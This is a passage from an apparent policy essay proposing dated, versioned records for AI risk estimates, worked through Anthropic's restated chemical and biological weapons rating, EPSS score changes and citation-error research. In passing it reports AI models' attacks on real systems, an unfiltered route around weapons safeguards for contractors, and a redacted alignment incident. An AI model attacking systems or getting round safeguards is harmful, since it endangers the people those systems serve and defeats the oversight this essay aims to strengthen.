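| Horizon | The start and end of the period | EPSS: 30 days from publication |
| Elicitation date | When people or a model produced the estimate | PROV: time of creation; EPSS: date of each score |
| Evidence cutoff | The end of the systematic search for evidence | None in either |
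| Source version | The edition, wave or release, with an archived copy | PROV: primary source; EPSS: dated daily file |
| Method version | The procedure, including the scale behind any probability word | EPSS: version of the forecasting model |
| Model version | The AI models and safeguards assessed, and the coverage date | PROV: link from one version of a thing to the thing in general |
| Assumptions | What the estimators took for granted | None in either |
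| Owner | Who has to review the estimate | PROV: attribution to a person or organisation |
| Review triggers | Events that force a review, and a maximum age | None in either |
| Status | Current, under review, updated, restated or withdrawn | PROV, in part: time at which a version stopped being valid |
| Replaced entry | A link to the previous estimate | PROV: revision link |

### Precedents in PROV and EPSS

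The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, adopted PROV in 2013. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013) illustrates it with a blog post about crime statistics whose first version contains a spelling mistake. The record for that version shows when it was created, when it stopped being valid ten minutes later, and which government data it was based on. It also links to a permanent entry for the post, so a reader who has the misspelled version can find the latest one. With links like these, the officials in the invented hacking example could have traced the word "low" from the safety case back to the panel.

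A revision link in PROV means only that the new version keeps much of the old content. It doesn't show whether the old version was wrong or just out of date, so an estimate record needs a separate status field. PROV also has no built-in terms for assumptions or review triggers, though users can add their own. Both fields have precedents in the assumptions that US credit rating agencies must disclose and the conditions that developers must list under the EU Code.

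EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores daily and keeps the old files, which include the version of the forecasting model. Anyone can look up a score from any day since April 14, 2021. But the sample response in FIRST's guide to its lookup service contains only the flaw, score, rank and date, without the model version.

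The missing version matters on days when the forecasting model changes. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, the company that produces the scores, announced version 5 for June 15, 2026. On that day the score for one flaw rose from 0.09% to 0.69%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613*, and the score for another rose from 0.07% to 0.21%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5913*. Both pages list dates and scores but no versions. The new model is a more likely cause than a sudden change among attackers, but a security team could conclude from the first page that the flaw had become more than seven times as dangerous overnight.

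### The February weapons rating, before and after

Anthropic's restated rating for known chemical and biological weapons needs two entries, one for the original rating and one for the restatement. Adding the second entry changes only the status of the first.

| Field | As published in February 2026 | As restated in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Anthropic's models add a "very low but not negligible" catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons | The same risk was "low" |
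| Horizon | None stated with the rating | None in the accounts by The Next Web and Mowshowitz |
| Elicitation date | By February 2026 | By August 14, 2026 |
| Evidence cutoff | None stated with the rating | After the search of contractors' conversations; exact date not reported |
| Source version | February risk report, section 4 | August risk report, section 4.6.1 |
| Method version | Staff judgement under policy version 3.0; no strict definition of "very low" | Staff judgement under policy version 3.4; no strict definition of "low" |
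| Model version | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 with stronger safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4 with basic ones | Anthropic's models as of February |
| Assumptions | The filters cover everyone except vetted users; attackers need help over weeks or months | The filters did not cover about 50,000 contractors; other gaps are more likely than Anthropic had thought |
| Owner | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Review triggers | Changes in safeguards, new ways around the filters, and others; a new report within three to six months | Suggested: discovery of another gap that was open in February |
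| Status | Restated on August 14, 2026 | Current, for February 2026 only |
| Replaced entry | None; Anthropic's first risk report on this harm | The February entry |

The two blank horizons are the most serious omission, because without a period nobody can compare either rating with another company's.

The model version field has to list the model a company rates separately from the models it tested. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic cited this result in February but did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6. It gave the newer model the stronger safeguards anyway, so relying on the old result probably did little to distort the rating. But a writer who quotes 2.53 as a result for Opus 4.6 is attributing it to the wrong model.

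A record by itself would probably not have exposed the missing filters. Anthropic wrote in February that it regularly checked whether its models had the promised safeguards on every platform. It had also counted the people it exempted from the filters: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and government users with security clearances. But it did not count the contractors on its feedback platforms. If the assumptions field had listed every way to reach the models, an outside reviewer could at least have asked whether the list was complete.

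### A forecast with numbers

Anthropic's headline ratings are verbal, but the analysis behind one of the August ratings also contains numbers. According to Mowshowitz, the company divided the risk of a new weapon far more damaging than COVID-19 into three steps. It gave each well-resourced group a 1–10% chance of trying to develop one and each attempt a 1–10% chance of success. It then gave a finished weapon a 5–20% chance per decade of deliberate or accidental use. Multiplying the three gives the risk from one group:

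*low end: 1% × 1% × 5% = 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000*

*high end: 10% × 10% × 20% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500*

Anthropic considers a total risk of 1 in 50 per decade to be on the high end, and mentions estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Both figures are ten times the risk from one group, which fits an assumption of about ten groups. Mowshowitz asks how many groups there are, and the answer belongs next to the estimate, along with the unit. The high-end risk is 0.2% per decade for one group, and the total of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2% per year, so a writer who copies "0.2%" without its unit could be wrong by a factor of ten.

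| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | A well-resourced group develops a new chemical or biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, and someone uses or accidentally releases it: 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 |
| Horizon | Ten years; start date not reported |
| Elicitation date | By August 14, 2026 |
| Evidence cutoff | Not reported |
| Source version | August risk report, as described in Mowshowitz's review |
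| Method version | Three probabilities multiplied together, then by the number of groups |
| Model version | Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026 |
| Assumptions | About ten groups, inferred from the arithmetic |
| Owner | Anthropic |
| Review triggers | Suggested: news of another weapons programme, or a model that can replace scarce specialists |
| Status | Current |
| Replaced entry | February's verbal rating for novel weapons |

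Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental release. He can say which ones because Anthropic gave them separately. If Anthropic had given only the verdict "low, with substantial uncertainty", he could have disagreed with the conclusion but not with a particular input.

### The argument and its premises

The case for keeping such records depends on four premises:

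1. Readers act on risk estimates.
2. Estimates change faster than the documents that cite them.
3. Readers cannot detect these changes unaided.
4. Recording an estimate costs less than the errors that result from not recording it.

People act on some estimates. Security teams use EPSS to decide which flaws to repair first, because the older approach of repairing every flaw above a set severity can require work on more than half of all published flaws. AI companies also cite their own ratings to justify decisions. In February, Anthropic said that continuing to develop and release models passed a cost-benefit test, partly because it believed the risks were low. It is harder to find an official or a customer who decided differently because a company's rating was "low" instead of "very low". A sceptic could add that companies choose ratings to fit decisions they have already made. If so, a record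 would improve those decisions less, but outsiders would need it more, to check whether the evidence came before the decision.

The argument requires only that an estimate and the documents that cite it change at different times. The February report, for example, still has its original rating. The premise that estimates change faster than documents is too strong. Anthropic changed its policy four times between two risk reports, while its rating for novel weapons kept the same wording. The February rating for known weapons did not go out of date, since it was wrong from the start.

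Some readers notice changes without help. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentioned the restatement a day after Anthropic published it, and The Next Web and Mowshowitz also found it. But they were reading the new report closely, all 186 pages in Mowshowitz's case. Someone who has only the February report, or a policy paper that quotes it, has no reason to look for a correction.

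Research on citations suggests that many writers and editors don't compare a claim with its source even when they have the source. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations, meaning claims that an author attributes to a source. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. One minor error turned "42 abscesses in 40 patients" into 42 patients. In one serious error, the cited source didn't mention the medical condition at all. If each of three citations in a chain had an independent 16.9% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 43%.

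Quotation accuracy has not improved since the 1980s; newer reviews report lower error rates because they calculate them differently. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives earlier reviews' estimates as about 20 to 25%. Mogull obtained a lower rate by dividing the errors by the number of quotations checked instead of the number of references. Authors often quote the same reference more than once, on average 1.56 times in the studies that counted. Twenty errors in 100 references make 20%, but if authors quoted those references 156 times, the rate is 13%. Baethge and Jergas also counted by quotations, and estimated their number where a study had not reported it. When they applied this method to the 28 studies in their earlier review, they got 17.0%, almost the same as for all 46 studies.

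These studies concern medicine, and their rates vary widely. They also measure a different error from the one an estimate record is mainly meant to prevent. A writer who quotes Anthropic's February rating as "very low but not negligible" would pass every check in these studies, even in December, because the quotation is accurate. If authors and editors miss mismatches that they could find by opening the source, they will probably miss corrections that the source doesn't contain. But people who don't open the source may not open the record either, so the status has to appear beside the estimate.

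The premise about cost has the least evidence behind it. If a record costs *C* to make and has a probability *q* of preventing an error that would cost *L*, it is worth making when:

*q × L > C*

Suppose a specialist spends three hours on a record, at a cost of $300, and the estimate supports a decision that would lose $1 million if the estimate were out of date. The record pays for itself if its chance of preventing that error, *q*, is at least 1 in 3,300. A much smaller chance would be enough for a decision to release a powerful AI model, because the possible loss is much larger. But nobody has measured *q* for AI risk estimates, and there is no known case in which an outdated AI rating led to a disaster. A record is plausibly worth its cost when the estimate supports a release or a central claim in a safety case. For a number that appears once as background, a good citation is enough.

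### Precision and paperwork

Companies have good reasons to fear false precision, but a record doesn't require it. Most of the fields are facts about the estimate, such as the elicitation date, which can be exact even when the opinion is very vague. A company can also leave "very low" in words, as the entries for the February rating show. If it has numbers, publishing the range can reveal more doubt than the verbal rating does. The two ends of Anthropic's range for novel weapons differ by a factor of 400, which few readers would guess from "substantial uncertainty".

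Even a true probability can mislead if the event is vague. EPSS forecasts whether attackers will exploit a flaw "in the wild", which sounds like anywhere in the world. According to CERT/CC (2022), a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, in version 2 this meant roughly that a detection system had raised an alarm on the network of a participating customer of one of two security companies. Only about 10% of listed flaws had a detection rule that could raise such an alarm. A security team protecting factory equipment could see a low score for a flaw that attackers were already using against factories. The exact claim field is meant to prevent this misreading, and it matters more for numbers than for words because readers trust numbers more.

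A completed form may still make a guess look like a measurement. The best protection is to leave gaps visible, because a reader learns more about the quality of an estimate from "None stated" in the horizon field than from a plausible period that somebody added later to complete the form.

Keeping these records does add administrative work, but software can do much of it. Version 5 of EPSS covers more than 318,000 flaws, and nobody fills in the dates by hand. Recording changes to a text can also take very little work. A two-sentence note at the top of CERT/CC's EPSS article gives the date and reason for two changes. CERT/CC corrected factual errors on June 9, 2022, including the name of a company it had confused with two others, and edited the article on June 14 because the EPSS group had published answers to common questions.

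Assumptions and review triggers take more work because they require thought. At three hours each, fifty important estimates in a safety case would take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time. That is manageable for a company that writes 186-page risk reports. AI developers also do much of this thinking anyway when they write a safety case, and someone who can't name the assumptions behind an estimate isn't ready to rely on it. The work could be a heavy load for a small research group, but such a group could start with the exact claim, the horizon, the elicitation date and the source version. It already knows these, and readers can't reconstruct them later.

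### Legal exposure and secrecy

Precise dates make a company easier to criticise. After Anthropic disclosed its models' attacks on real systems, Rep. Casar's office used the company's own dates in a follow-up letter to argue that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have found it. Critics would have had less evidence if the company had written only "earlier this year", so a cautious lawyer may conclude that vague dates are safer.

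The same dates can also protect a company that relies on the good-faith exceptions in California and New York. Without a record, the company has to use old emails to reconstruct what it knew, and the other side may read those emails too. The protection is weakest for companies with something to hide, whose records the public most needs.

The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its missing filters. The rivals may fear the consequences, may not have looked for such a gap, or may not have had one. The objection is therefore partly right, in that some companies would probably disclose less if every record were public and every correction could be used in court. US courts generally don't accept a later safety repair as proof of negligence, because people might otherwise avoid making repairs. Legislators could encourage disclosure by adopting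 a similar rule for corrections that a company publishes promptly. The company would still be liable for the original harm.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold the contents of some fields than to keep no record at all. A description of an unfiltered route to a model is useful to an attacker until the company closes that route, but a date or version number seldom is. In its February report, Anthropic removed one of the sections on its safeguards and one of the eight ways an attacker might get help from its models, and marked both places so that readers know the argument has parts they can't see. A record could also mark where a confidential assumption has been removed, and its status could change to "under review" without a stated reason.

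Someone other than the owner should check what the owner withholds. For its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) gave all the redacted text to the evaluator METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In August, Mythos 5 reviewed the draft report and objected to a redaction. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment, and the model argued that Anthropic could have described the incident more generally. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but published the report without a more general description. An outside reviewer with the power to require one might have obtained it.

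### Revisions timed to suit a release

A company that wants to release a model could revise an inconvenient estimate the week before and still complete every field of the new record honestly. A record can't enforce the higher bar that Mowshowitz demands of a company's conduct when a release is pending, but it can show the sequence of events. If the lower estimate was elicited three days before the release and only the method version changed, readers can ask why the company changed its method then.

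EPSS offers a better way to change a method. Its developers announced the date of version 5 in advance and compared it with version 4 on the same data, from May 4, 2026. They measured how well each version ranks the flaws that attackers exploit, on a scale where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect forecast 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*, paying customers can also get scores from both the old and new versions, with the time each score was calculated. A customer who sees a score jump can therefore check whether it also jumped under the old version. An AI developer has no comparable data on catastrophes to show that its new method is better, but it can announce a change before it knows how the next model will perform.

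Delayed reviews are harder to detect than revised estimates. A developer that suspects its "very low" rating is out of date may prefer to start the review after the release, and in the meantime the record will still list the rating as current, with its old date. Setting a maximum age for estimates limits this delay. Review triggers also help, provided the developer wrote them before it had a reason to avoid them and someone else can see when one has occurred.

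An owner could also alter an old entry to make it look as though it had always been right. Under PROV, adding or removing a statement creates a new set of statements, but this helps only if the earlier set survives. Lee and colleagues propose a registry where AI safety cases would remain available after an outside body had validated them, so that overseers could trace changes between versions. If estimate records were stored there too, the owner would no longer hold the only copy. Until such a registry exists, a dated copy in a public archive offers much of the same protection for any record that a company publishes.
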